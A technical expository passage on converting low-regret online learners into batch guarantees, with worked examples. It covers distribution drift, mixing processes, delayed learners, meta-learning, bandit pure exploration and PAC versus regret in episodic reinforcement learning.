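The algorithms behind that bound take time proportional to the number of candidates. In 2024, Wu and coauthors published the first algorithm that is efficient when it can call a routine for finding the best predictor on a given data set. Its regret is of order $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. Okoroafor and colleagues recover a regret of order $\sqrt T$, again up to logarithmic factors, by restricting the adversary to a known class of labelling functions. In each round, their learner uses the features it has already seen to estimate how every predictor would do on average against the adversary's latest function. The regret depends on the combined complexity of the predictor class and the labelling class, so the bound is useless if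 the adversary can choose any function.

A smoothed adversary chooses a distribution for each instance instead of a single point, and the distribution can't concentrate too much on a small region. If the density of the load is at most ten times the uniform density, the load falls in a given interval of width 0.001 with probability at most 1%. Once the learner has narrowed the strength down to such an interval, the adversary can rarely force a mistake. Okoroafor and colleagues note that many results for smoothed adversaries require the learner to know the underlying distribution or to sample from it. One exception is a 2024 result by Block and coauthors, which allows the distribution to be unknown if a single member of the class determines all the labels.

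### Turning offline estimators into online ones

Batch methods are often simpler than online ones, so it would be convenient to convert batch methods into online ones. Foster, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation*, study when this is possible. An offline estimator only has to be accurate on the inputs in its training data, but an online estimator is tested on the next input, which may be very different from the earlier ones.

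The heaviest-load rule shows why one can't just retrain a batch method in every round. Suppose the ropes can hold 1,023 kg and the loads arrive in increasing order, starting at 1 kg. The rule is always right about the past loads, but it predicts that every new load will break the rope, so it makes 1,023 mistakes, while the halving algorithm makes at most 10.

Foster and colleagues let the learner see the inputs and a series of offline estimates, but not the outcomes. For a finite class of $K$ functions, they construct a learner whose total online error is at most of order $(\beta+1)\ln K$, where $\beta$ bounds the total error of each offline estimate on the past inputs. The learner has to combine estimates from different rounds, because no method that uses only the latest estimate can achieve low error in general.

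The obstacles from the start of the section remain with this conversion. For yes-or-no classification with an infinite class, the conversion is possible exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite, so it is impossible for ropes of arbitrary strength. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time method can perform it in general. Estimating conditional probabilities is an exception, because working from offline estimates is computationally no harder than online estimation with full access to the data.

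## What if the rounds are dependent or the distribution changes?

Real buyers rarely satisfy the i.i.d. assumption exactly, because incomes change and customers who arrive together often have similar budgets. The guarantee can fail completely without the assumption, as it did for the 10,000 copied buyers. If the departure from i.i.d. is milder, the guarantee only weakens, by an amount we can calculate.

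### A different distribution at the end

Suppose the practice buyers are i.i.d. draws from $D$, but the last buyer comes from another distribution $D'$. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

$$\varepsilon = d_{\mathrm{TV}}(D, D') = \sup_A |D(A) - D'(A)|.$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. If the share of buyers with value 0.90 falls from 50% to 40%, and all other buyers have value 0.40, the distance is 0.10.

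Going from $D$ to $D'$ means moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability from some instances to others. With losses between 0 and 1, this changes any predictor's expected loss by at most $\varepsilon$. Write $L'$ for the risk under $D'$ and $h'$ for the best predictor under $D'$. Applying the change once to the learner's predictor $\hat h$ and once to $h'$ gives

$$L'(\hat h) - L'(h') \;\le\; L(\hat h) - L(h') + 2\varepsilon \;\le\; L(\hat h) - \min_{h \in \mathcal H} L(h) + 2\varepsilon.$$

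The bound on excess risk therefore increases by at most twice the total variation distance. For the seller, it rises from 0.0152 to 0.2152. Her actual excess risk may be much smaller. A price of 0.90 now earns 0.36 on average and a price of 0.40 earns 0.40, so posting 0.90 has an excess risk of 0.04. But the factor of two is necessary in general. If a fair coin changes to one that lands heads 40% of the time, the excess risk of always guessing heads rises from zero to 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

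Total variation can also exaggerate a change. If every buyer's value rises by 0.005, to 0.405 or 0.905, the old and new distributions have no values in common and their distance is 1. Yet every price on the seller's grid earns exactly what it did before. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, therefore use the discrepancy, which is the largest change in risk for any predictor in the class:

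$$\mathrm{disc}(D, D') = \sup_{h \in \mathcal H} |L'(h) - L(h)|.$$

It is at most the total variation distance for losses in $[0,1]$, and it can replace $\varepsilon$ in the derivation if the learner is proper. It is zero in the example.

### Drift during the run

The distribution may also change a little in every round. Let each $z_t$ be an independent draw from its own distribution $D_t$, and let $\varepsilon_t$ be the discrepancy between $D_t$ and the distribution of the final instance. The argument above now applies round by round, so the predictor from a random round has an expected excess risk on the final instance of at most

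$$\frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}_T]}{T} + \frac{2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T \varepsilon_t.$$

Mohri and Muñoz Medina derive the same penalty for empirical risk minimisation.

Low regret does not reduce this penalty. Suppose 9,000 buyers with value 0.90 come first, then 1,000 with value 0.40, and the next buyer also has value 0.40. The best fixed price is 0.90, which earns 8,100, and Hedge earns at least 7,948 in expectation by posting prices near 0.90 in almost every round. When the change comes, the price 0.40 trails 0.90 by 4,500 in total revenue, and it makes up only 400 of that in the remaining rounds. A price drawn from a random round will therefore almost certainly earn nothing from the next buyer, who would have paid 0.40.

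A seller who always posts the last value she saw adapts much faster. She earns about 8,500, so her regret is about −400. Yet nine in ten of her prices are still 0.90, so a random draw will probably pick one of them, although her latest price is the right one here.

One remedy is to use only the last $m$ rounds. If the discrepancy between consecutive distributions is at most $\Delta$, a seller who runs Hedge on the last $m$ buyers has a bound of

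$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2m}} + (m+1)\Delta.$$

Suppose the share of buyers with value 0.90 changes by at most 0.001 percentage points from one buyer to the next, so $\Delta = 0.00001$. Over 10,000 buyers the share can change by up to 10 percentage points, and the bound for the whole run is 0.115. For the last 1,800 buyers the bound is 0.054, which is about the lowest for any window. A longer history doesn't help, because the older buyers may have come from a very different market.

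For a class with VC dimension $d$, the best window gives an error of order $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$, so halving the error requires the drift to be eight times slower. Mohri and Muñoz Medina credit this rate to Long and the proof that it is the best possible to Barve and Long. Both results use an older measure of drift based on total variation. Mohri and Muñoz Medina also extend online-to-batch conversion to unequal weights on the rounds and choose the weights that minimise the resulting bound.

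Choosing the window this way requires knowing $\Delta$. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives a method that adapts to the data instead, with almost the same error as an algorithm given the size of the drift. *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (Baby, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method for online learners. It keeps about $\ln T$ copies of a learner, each using a different length of past data, and chooses among them in every round. This improved accuracy on several text and image datasets.

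### Dependence that fades with time

Now suppose the distribution stays the same, but the buyers arrive in coach parties. All members of a party have the same value, which is 0.40 or 0.90 with equal probability. After each buyer, there is a 10% chance that the next one belongs to a new party. This process is stationary, meaning that its joint distribution doesn't change when shifted in time. Knowing one buyer's value helps a lot in predicting the next buyer's value, but hardly at all in predicting the value of the buyer 100 places later.

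A process like this is called mixing. Let $\varphi(g)$ be twice the largest total variation distance, over all possible pasts, between $D$ and the distribution of the instance $g$ rounds from now given that past. Mixing means that $\varphi(g)$ tends to zero as $g$ grows. For the coach parties, $\varphi(g) = 0.9^g$, because this is the chance that the buyer $g$ rounds later still belongs to the same party. This chance is 0.9 for the next buyer and about 0.005 for the buyer 50 rounds later. A weaker condition, $\beta$-mixing, averages the distance over possible pasts instead of taking the largest.

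As with the copied buyers, low regret doesn't guarantee low excess risk here. A seller who always posts the last value she saw has an average regret of about −0.18, but a price from a random round has an expected excess risk of 0.025 against an independent new buyer. *The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data* (Agarwal and Duchi, 2011) gives a similar example.

They therefore also require the learner to be stable, which means that it changes its predictor only slightly in each round. This rules out a seller who jumps between 0.40 and 0.90. For convex losses, their proof has four steps:

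1. Compare the predictor $h_t$ with the instance $z_{t+g-1}$, which arrives $g$ rounds after the last one that $h_t$ depends on. Because of mixing, the expected difference between its loss and that of the best predictor is within $\varphi(g)$ of its excess risk.
2. Replace $h_t$ by $h_{t+g-1}$, the predictor that the learner actually used on that instance. Stability keeps the change in loss small.
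3. Allow for the $g-1$ rounds at each end of the run that have no partner.
4. Add up the rounds, apply the regret bound and divide by $T$.

If the change of predictor after round $t$ alters no loss by more than $\kappa_t$, and these limits never increase, the average predictor has an expected excess risk of at most

$$\frac{\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}_T]}{T} + \varphi(g) + \frac{g-1}{T}\Big(2 + \sum_{t=1}^T \kappa_t\Big).$$

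A larger gap reduces the second term and increases the third. For online gradient descent, $\kappa_t$ is typically of order $1/\sqrt t$, so the third term is of order $g/\sqrt T$. If $\varphi(g)$ falls exponentially, a gap of order $\ln T$ makes the second term negligible. The excess risk is then of order $(\ln T)/\sqrt T$, compared with $1/\sqrt T$ for i.i.d. data. This result answered a question Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had left open.

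Agarwal and Duchi also prove a high-probability version. They split the run into $g$ interleaved sequences, each containing every $g$-th round, so that each sequence behaves almost like a martingale. The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality then adds a term of order $\sqrt{g\ln(g/\delta)/T}$, roughly as if the run had only $T/g$ independent instances.

All these bounds are for a final buyer drawn independently from $D$. If the final buyer instead comes from the same stream, $g$ rounds after the last practice buyer, the total variation argument adds another $\varphi(g)$ to the bound. For the coach parties, this term is 0.005 when $g = 50$, but 0.9 for the next buyer, who probably belongs to the same party. Agarwal and Duchi handle this by measuring average performance over many future instances, without trying to guarantee good performance on the first few.

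### Learning with a delay

Stability is unnecessary if the learner ignores its most recent data. Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, let each predictor depend only on instances that are at least $g$ rounds old. The data behind $h_t$ is then already $g$ rounds older than the instance $h_t$ is evaluated on, so the proof doesn't need to swap predictors. They apply this delay to Lugosi and Neu's imaginary player, and note that it would also improve Agarwal and Duchi's conversion.

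The delay increases the learner's regret. A simple way to build a delayed learner is to run $g$ copies of an ordinary one and rotate through them, so that each copy plays every $g$-th round and receives its feedback before it plays again. If the ordinary learner has regret at most $R(T)$, the copies together have regret at most $gR(T/g)$. For Hedge, this is $\sqrt g$ times the usual bound, and without further assumptions on the losses no method can improve on order $\sqrt{gT}$.

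For the seller with coach parties, the expected excess risk of a price from a random round is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{g\ln K}{2T}} + \frac{\varphi(g)}{2}.$$

Half of $\varphi(g)$ is enough because the process is stationary, so a fixed price has the same expected loss in every round. With 100 prices and 10,000 buyers, the bound depends on the gap as follows:

| Gap $g$ | Average regret bound | Penalty for dependence | Total |
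|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0152 | 0.4500 | 0.4652 |
| 10 | 0.0480 | 0.1743 | 0.2223 |
| 35 | 0.0898 | 0.0125 | 0.1023 |
| 80 | 0.1357 | 0.0001 | 0.1358 |

The best gap is about 35. Her bound is then almost seven times what it would be for independent buyers.

Abélès and colleagues bound the generalization gap of any learning algorithm. If the penalty for dependence falls exponentially with the gap $g$ between rounds, like $e^{-g/\tau}$, setting $g$ to about $\tau\ln n$ gives the i.i.d. rate, apart from a factor of about $\sqrt{\tau\ln n}$. If the penalty falls only like $1/g$, the rate drops from $n^{-1/2}$ to $n^{-1/3}$. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 then takes a million examples instead of 10,000. The penalty measures only how far conditioning on the past can lower a predictor's expected loss below its risk. If a strongly dependent disturbance adds between 0 and 0.001 to otherwise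 independent losses, the penalty is at most 0.001, however large the total variation distance is.

In *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion*, Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi (2024) independently bounded the same generalization gap by requiring a stable player instead of a delay. They prove that exponential weights is stable in their sense if the loss changes smoothly with both the predictor and the instance. They argue that their bound is better when the algorithm's output is far from the starting weights, because a delay multiplies the divergence term while their method only adds a separate term. But if each method's learning rate is tuned to the divergence, both bounds have a main term of order $\sqrt{g\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_1)/n}$.

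Each group also describes its own mixing assumption as the weaker one. Abélès and colleagues need expected losses to be close to the risks after every possible past. Chatterjee and colleagues' bound in expectation requires closeness only on average over pasts, but for the whole distribution of the data rather than just the expected losses. Neither condition implies the other.

Later papers extend the delayed approach. *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (2024) covers data such as house prices, where neighbouring houses are similar but there is no order in time. It replaces the gap in time with distance in a graph and splits the data into groups of points that are all far apart from each other. The bound is better when fewer groups are needed. *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise* (2025) uses the delayed game, again with interleaved copies of exponential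 weights, to build confidence sets when observations have mixing noise. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) converts ordinary online linear methods into ones that handle delays of varying length, and separates the part of the new methods' regret that depends on the delay from the rest.

### When the rate of mixing is unknown

To choose the gap well, the learner has to know how quickly the dependence fades. Chatterjee and colleagues note that without knowing something about the structure of a process, there is no practical way to find this rate, or even to tell whether the process is mixing.

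*Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* (Banerjee and Alquier, 2026) avoids the problem for processes that occasionally start afresh, independently of their past. The coach parties do this whenever a new party begins. The learner must be able to see these restarts, and the bound uses the observed lengths of the cycles between them. It still contains one unknown term, which is negligible if very long cycles are exponentially rare but can matter if they are more common. The paper doesn't use online learning.

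With a mean cycle length of $m$, the error in estimating a risk is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, and no method can improve on this in general. The parties have ten members on average, so 10,000 buyers give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. A seller who can see where each party begins could run Hedge on just the first member of each. Her bound would be about 0.048, less than half her bound with the best delay. The delay wastes more data because it must outlast most parties. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) makes a similar point about mixing bounds in general, which is that the standard technique can use only one data point per mixing time.

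### Samples with arbitrary dependence

Tao and Lu (2020), in *From Online to Non-i.i.d. Batch Learning*, make no assumption about dependence when they convert an online classifier. Their guarantee uses the worst-permutation mistake bound $M$, which is the largest number of mistakes that the online algorithm would make on the given sample in any order. The algorithm must change its classifier only after a mistake. Their basic method is to:

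1. Run the algorithm through the sample, deleting every example on which it makes a mistake.
2. Continue with the remaining examples, without resetting the algorithm, until it gets through a whole pass without a mistake.
3. Return the current classifier.

This classifier is wrong on at most $M$ of the $n$ original examples. If the deleted examples came first, in the order they were deleted, followed by all the others, the algorithm would make a mistake on every deleted example and on none of the rest, because its correct predictions along the way never changed the classifier. So at most $M$ examples were deleted, and the final classifier is right about all the others.

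If the Perceptron makes at most 25 mistakes on 10,000 emails in any order, the method misfiles at most 0.25% of them. Duplicating the emails can reduce this to zero. Suppose the limit of 25 comes from a wide gap between the classes, so that it also holds for a sample with 26 copies of each email. If the method misfiled one email, it would get all 26 copies wrong, which is more than the limit allows. Tao and Lu also give a version for samples that no classifier fits perfectly. In experiments with the Perceptron on 15 datasets, their methods generally had much lower training errors than picking a random round or the longest survivor from a run on randomly resampled data.

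These are all errors on the training sample. If the sample is 10,000 copies of one email, a classifier can get every copy right and still misclassify most other emails. Bounding the risk requires a separate theorem about the generalization gap, such as those for mixing processes, so this step again requires assumptions about dependence.

### Arbitrary sequences

*Time series prediction and online learning* (2016) gives guarantees for predictors derived from low-regret algorithms, even when the data are neither stationary nor mixing. To be useful, such a guarantee must still account for how much the next instance can differ from the past.

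In an arbitrary sequence, nothing limits how far the next round can differ from the earlier ones. A buyer with value 0.05 can follow ten thousand buyers with value 0.90. The regret bound still holds for the rounds already played, but it gives no guarantee for the next one.

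## Does the argument carry over to tasks, bandits and reinforcement learning?

An instance can be an entire learning task or a long series of decisions, as well as something small like the buyers, emails and coin flips used so far. The conversion proof only needs a loss that depends on the predictor and the instance, a final instance drawn like the others, and a predictor that the learner fixes before seeing it. With these larger instances, low regret is harder to achieve and can be a poor guide to the quality of the final choice.

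### Learning a whole task in each round

Suppose a company trains a separate spam filter for each customer, using 100 emails the customer has labelled. Customers disagree about what counts as spam, but their best filters are similar, so the company looks for a good starting point for the next customer's filter. This is called meta-learning. Each instance is now a customer, and the loss of a starting point is the regret of training that customer's filter from it.

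Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019), in *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning*, analyse this problem for convex losses. In task $t$, the learner goes through $m$ examples one by one with the filters $\theta_{t,1},\dots,\theta_{t,m}$. The task-averaged regret over $T$ tasks is

$$\bar R=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m\ell_{t,i}(\theta_{t,i})-\min_\theta\sum_{i=1}^m\ell_{t,i}(\theta)\Big).$$

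The minimum is inside the outer sum, so every customer has their own benchmark. More customers alone therefore won't make $\bar R$ vanish.

If the customers are i.i.d. and so are the emails of each customer, the conversion works at two levels:

1. Across tasks, the company picks a past customer at random and starts from the point it used for that customer. This point is independent of the new customer, so the expected regret on the new customer's emails is $\mathbb E[\bar R]$.
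2. Within the new task, the company trains on $m$ emails and averages the $m$ filters. By the ordinary conversion, the expected excess risk of the average is at most the expected regret divided by $m$.

Together, these steps bound the expected excess risk on a new customer by $\mathbb E[\bar R]/m$. Khodak and colleagues also prove a version that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the past tasks, which adds $\sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)/T}$ to the bound.

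How small is $\bar R$? Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and starting point $\phi$ has a regret of at most

$$\frac{\|\theta_t^*-\phi\|^2}{2\eta}+\eta G^2m$$

on task $t$, where $\theta_t^*$ is the customer's best filter and $G$ limits the size of the gradients. Let $V^2$ be the average squared distance between $\phi$ and the customers' best filters. With the best learning rate, $\bar R$ is at most $\sqrt2\,GV\sqrt m$, so the excess risk is at most $\sqrt2\,GV/\sqrt m$. For $G=1$ and 100 emails, this is 0.14 if $V=1$ and 0.014 if $V=0.1$. A starting point that is ten times closer saves as much as a hundred times more emails would.

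The company doesn't know the best starting point, but it can start from the average of the earlier customers' best filters. The extra regret per customer then shrinks like $(\ln T)/T$. Adding customers can't remove the remaining regret. If all the best filters lie in a ball of diameter $D^*$, an adversary can force any learner to have a task-averaged regret of at least $GD^*\sqrt m/4$, so a new customer always has to supply some emails.

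To see whether real tasks are this similar, Khodak and colleagues built 812 text-classification tasks from Wikipedia sentences. They restricted the parameters to a ball of radius 1, and the best parameters for the larger tasks fell within a radius of 0.32. By the calculation above, and ignoring constants, this smaller radius would reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about ten.

The regret bound is convex in $\phi$, so Jensen's inequality also covers the average of all the starting points, and there is no need to choose a past customer at random. Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods*, use this average and reduce the extra term to $B\sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)/(mT)}$. The term is smaller because it depends on the bound on one task's regret, which never exceeds $B\sqrt m$ for some constant $B$, instead of the regret itself, which can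 be as large as $m$. With 1,000 customers, 100 emails each and $\delta=0.05$, the term drops from 0.155 to $0.0155B$. The 95% confidence concerns only the past customers. The bound still averages over new customers, so the filter may be poor for an unusual one.

### Bandits

A seller who learns only whether her own price led to a sale faces a multi-armed bandit problem. She has $K$ actions, called arms, each with its own fixed reward distribution. In each round she pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward.

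We can still define the instance as the list of rewards that all the arms would have given in that round. The learner sees only one entry, but the conversion proof doesn't depend on what she sees after choosing. The arm she chose in a random round therefore has an expected excess risk of at most the average regret, as before.

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, state this in terms of how often the learner played each arm. If she played arm $i$ in $T_i(n)$ of $n$ rounds, she recommends it with probability $T_i(n)/n$, which is the same as picking a random round. They call the excess risk of the recommendation the simple regret $r_n$, and

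$$\mathbb E[r_n]=\frac{\mathbb E[R_n]}n.$$

This is an equality because their cumulative regret $R_n$ compares the learner with the arm of highest mean reward, not with the best arm in hindsight.

The missing feedback makes regret larger. Every learner has an expected simple regret of at least $\frac1{20}\sqrt{K/n}$ on some problem with $K$ arms. Going from 100 to 10,000 arms multiplies this lower bound by ten, whereas the Hedge bound for full feedback rises by only 41%.

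### Why low regret can spoil the final choice

A learner with low regret rarely plays arms that look bad, so she learns little about them. Suppose a clinic knows that its standard treatment works for half of all patients. A new treatment works for either 40% or 60%. The clinic gives the new treatment to its first $k$ patients. If more than half of them recover, it gives the new treatment to everyone else. Otherwise, it returns to the standard one. After 10,000 patients, the clinic recommends the treatment it chose after the trial to one more patient.

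Let $p_k$ be the probability that the wrong treatment wins, which is the same whether the new treatment is better or worse. The two treatments differ by 10 percentage points, so the expected simple regret of the recommendation is $0.1p_k$. Expected cumulative regret is higher if the new treatment is worse. The table shows this case, where expected cumulative regret is $0.1k+0.1(10{,}000-k)p_k$.

| Trial size $k$ | Chance of a wrong choice | Cumulative regret | Simple regret, treatment of a random patient | Simple regret, winner of the trial |
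|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15% | 156 | 0.0156 | 0.0154 |
| 165 | 0.47% | 21 | 0.0021 | 0.00047 |
| 401 | 0.0026% | 40 | 0.0040 | 0.0000026 |
| 1,001 | below $10^{-8}$% | 100 | 0.0100 | below $10^{-11}$ |

A trial of 25 patients is too short for either purpose. Cumulative regret is lowest with about 165 patients. Beyond that, each extra patient adds 0.1 to the regret, but the chance of a wrong recommendation keeps falling exponentially. A clinic that minimises regret makes the wrong recommendation about once in 200 runs, compared with once in 39,000 runs for a clinic that accepts twice the regret.

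The conversion bound ranks these two clinics in the opposite order. Copying the treatment of a random patient works better when regret is lower, because that patient may have been in the trial. But we don't have to choose at random, and the winner of a longer trial is a much better choice.

If the clinic wrongly drops a good new treatment, the remaining patients can't reveal the mistake, because they all receive the standard one. Bubeck and colleagues turn this into a theorem for three or more arms that each succeed or fail. Suppose a learner's expected regret is at most of order $\varepsilon(n)$ on every such problem. Then for any set of distinct success rates below 1, the arms can be ordered so that

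$$\mathbb E[r_n]\ge\frac\Delta2\,e^{-D\varepsilon(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two best arms and $D$ is a constant that depends on the problem. The proof considers runs in which the best arm fails every time. The learner can't distinguish it from a useless arm, and to keep her regret low she must stop after about $\varepsilon(n)$ pulls. The probability that a good arm fails that many times in a row is only exponentially small in $\varepsilon(n)$.

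The best possible regret on a fixed problem grows like $\ln n$. With such a learner, the simple regret can't fall faster than some power of $n$, whichever arm she recommends. Playing all arms equally often and recommending the one with the best average does much better in the long run, with

$$\mathbb E[r_n]\le\sum_{i=1}^K\Delta_i\exp(-m\Delta_i^2),$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between arm $i$ and the best arm, and $m$ is the number of times she plays each arm, which is $n/K$ rounded down. Cleverer exploration improves on this. According to the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a method called Successive Rejects, which works in $K-1$ phases and drops one arm after each, is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

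But the theorem is about large $n$. With many arms and a moderate number of rounds, equal play gives each arm too few pulls, and a low-regret method can find a better arm by concentrating on the promising ones. Bubeck and colleagues saw this in simulations with 20 arms. The trade-off also disappears in worst-case bounds over all problems, where both approaches have simple regret of order $1/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on $K$.

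A learner may also want accurate estimates for all the arms, not just to find the best one. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) studies the trade-off between accurate estimates and low regret when the learner picks several arms at once. It describes the methods that can't do better on one without doing worse on the other, and how the trade-off depends on the amount of feedback.

### Episodes of reinforcement learning

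In reinforcement learning, an action affects both the current reward and the situation that follows. Suppose a doctor sees each patient for $H$ weekly visits. At each visit the patient is in one of $S$ states, the doctor chooses one of $A$ doses, and the dose affects the patient's state the following week. An episode is one patient's whole course of treatment. A policy specifies the dose for every state and visit, and its value $V^\pi$ is the expected total reward over an episode, where the reward at each visit is at most 1.

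Episodes can be independent, even though one patient's visits are not, if the patients' starting states come from a fixed distribution and treating one patient doesn't affect the next. We can think of each instance as a starting state and a complete table of what would happen next at every visit, in every state, after every dose, both drawn before the episode begins. The tables are i.i.d., and the doctor fixes her policy before each one is drawn. She then sees only the entries along the path that her doses produce.

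This makes exploration much harder than in a bandit problem. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin et al., 2018) gives an example in which the learner must choose the right action at each of the first $H/2$ steps to get any reward. With five actions and 20 steps, random choices succeed on average once in about 9.8 million episodes. Until her first success, a learner who chooses randomly has no feedback to improve on, and her regret grows in every episode.

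Jin and colleagues prove a regret bound for a version of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. Their version encourages exploration by adding a bonus to the estimates for rarely tried actions. For large $N$, its total regret over $N$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{H^4SAN}$, up to logarithmic factors.

This bound holds even if an adversary picks the starting states, but the conversion needs them to come from a fixed distribution. The conversion picks the policy $\pi$ from a random episode. The gap $V^*-V^\pi$ between its value and the optimal value $V^*$ is never negative, and on average it equals the regret per episode. By Markov's inequality, the gap is at most three times this average with probability at least 2/3. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same argument for random starting states by adding a first step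 to every episode, with a single action and no reward, so that all episodes start from the same state.

A success probability of 2/3 is low for a policy intended for use. Since the average gap falls like $1/\sqrt N$, reducing the failure probability from 1/3 to 1% with Markov's inequality alone takes about 1,100 times as many episodes. Drawing five random episodes from the same run and testing their policies on new patients takes far fewer episodes, much as Mehta's method tests predictors from separate batches. If the regret bound holds in that run, all five policies are bad with probability at most $(1/3)^5$, or 0.4%.

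*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) gives the first method whose expected regret matches the known lower bound up to a constant factor. For large $N$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{H^3SAN}$, without the logarithms in all earlier bounds. Most earlier methods used exploration bonuses large enough that their value estimates were almost never too low. The new bonus shrinks faster as the learner gains experience with an action, and the proof instead limits the effect of estimates that are too low. By the conversion, the policy from a randomly chosen episode has an expected gap of order $\sqrt{H^3SA/N}$.

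Zamir and colleagues also derive an algorithm that finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum with probability at least $1-\delta$. In some regimes it needs a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{H^3SA\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which is also optimal. Going from a failure probability of 1/3 to 1% now takes only about four times as many episodes.

### Regret doesn't count bad episodes

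Suppose a doctor uses the best policy for every patient except numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, who get the worst possible treatment. After a million patients, she has treated 1,000 of them badly, so her regret is at most $1{,}000H$. Her regret grows like $\sqrt N$, as it does for the best algorithms, but she never stops treating patients badly. A policy picked at random from the million she used is the best one 99.9% of the time, but her latest policy is the worst one, because 1,000,000 is a square number.

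Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) prove in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that, for any regret bound that grows without limit, some algorithm satisfies the bound on some problem and still makes infinitely many mistakes. They argue that regret is therefore a poor measure for medicine, where a few severe complications are not the same as many minor side effects.

The alternative is to count the episodes, over an endless run, in which the policy's gap exceeds $\varepsilon$. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee limits this count, $N_\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for one chosen $\varepsilon$. Its weakness is that a learner can satisfy it with a gap of $\varepsilon/2$ in every episode forever, and many PAC algorithms do stop learning once they are within $\varepsilon$. A PAC bound of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ therefore implies a regret bound no better than order $N^{2/3}$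 over $N$ episodes, even with the best choice of $\varepsilon$ for that $N$. For a million episodes that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt N$.

A uniform-PAC guarantee limits $N_\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon$ at once, again with probability at least $1-\delta$. The policies must then converge to the optimum, which excludes the doctor above. It also implies a good regret bound. Suppose $N_\varepsilon\le C/\varepsilon^2$ for every $\varepsilon$, and sort the gaps of the first $N$ episodes from largest to smallest. If the $j$-th gap is above $\varepsilon$, at least $j$ episodes have such a gap, so $j\le C/\varepsilon^2$. The $j$-th gap is therefore at most $\sqrt{C/j}$, and

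$$R_N\le\sum_{j=1}^N\sqrt{\frac Cj}\le2\sqrt{CN}.$$

The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this link for general bounds on $N_\varepsilon$ and notes that it can't be improved without further assumptions.

Counting also gives a better one-shot guarantee. At most $C/\varepsilon^2$ of the $N$ policies have a gap above $\varepsilon$, so a policy chosen uniformly at random has such a gap with probability at most $C/(\varepsilon^2N)$. This bound falls to 1% after $100C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, compared with $40{,}000C/\varepsilon^2$ using the regret bound and Markov's inequality.

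Standard low-regret algorithms aren't uniform-PAC. Their exploration bonuses grow with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, so they try every action infinitely often, even actions that look bad. Dann and colleagues built an algorithm, UBEV, whose bonus for an action depends only on how often the learner has tried that action. UBEV is uniform-PAC and has near-optimal regret.

Even a uniform-PAC bound doesn't limit when bad episodes happen, so the latest policy may be a bad one. In 2024, Liu and coauthors introduced a stronger guarantee, which bounds the gap in every round by an amount that shrinks over time. Low regret doesn't imply this guarantee. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) discusses a similar problem for agents that learn by playing against each other. The latest strategies of a leading low-regret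 method converge as play continues, but no single rate holds for all games.

### Randomised exploration

Dann and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and a finite PAC bound for small $\varepsilon$ on all two-armed bandits. To keep regret low on every problem, the learner must try each arm infinitely often, and each try of the worse arm counts as a bad round.

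Sukenik and Merlis (2026), in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that this proof assumes a deterministic learner. A randomised learner can explore without having a bad policy. Suppose a clinic gives each patient the worse treatment with probability 1%, and that treatment is 10 percentage points less effective. The policy's gap is 0.001, so no round counts as bad for $\varepsilon=0.01$, even though the clinic gives the worse treatment to infinitely many patients. Randomised learners can therefore have near-optimal regret and a finite PAC bound for every $\varepsilon$.

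A guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$ allows infinitely many bad rounds in the remaining runs. Sukenik and Merlis address this by bounding the expected number of bad rounds. If that number is finite for every $\varepsilon$, the policy's gap tends to zero with probability 1. No deterministic learner achieves this on all bandits with success-or-failure rewards, but Thompson sampling does, without being told $\varepsilon$. Thompson sampling is randomised and plays each arm with its probability of being the best, given the data so far. The policy's gap is the right measure for a single new patient because it is the expected loss from using that policy once.

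## What does the guarantee say about one important decision?

The conversion theorem bounds the expected loss on a final instance drawn from the same distribution as the others. But the most important decision may belong to a rare kind that is recognisable in advance, such as the one email in a thousand that comes from a hospital. A predictor can have a low average loss and still fail on every case of that kind.

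### Dividing by the frequency

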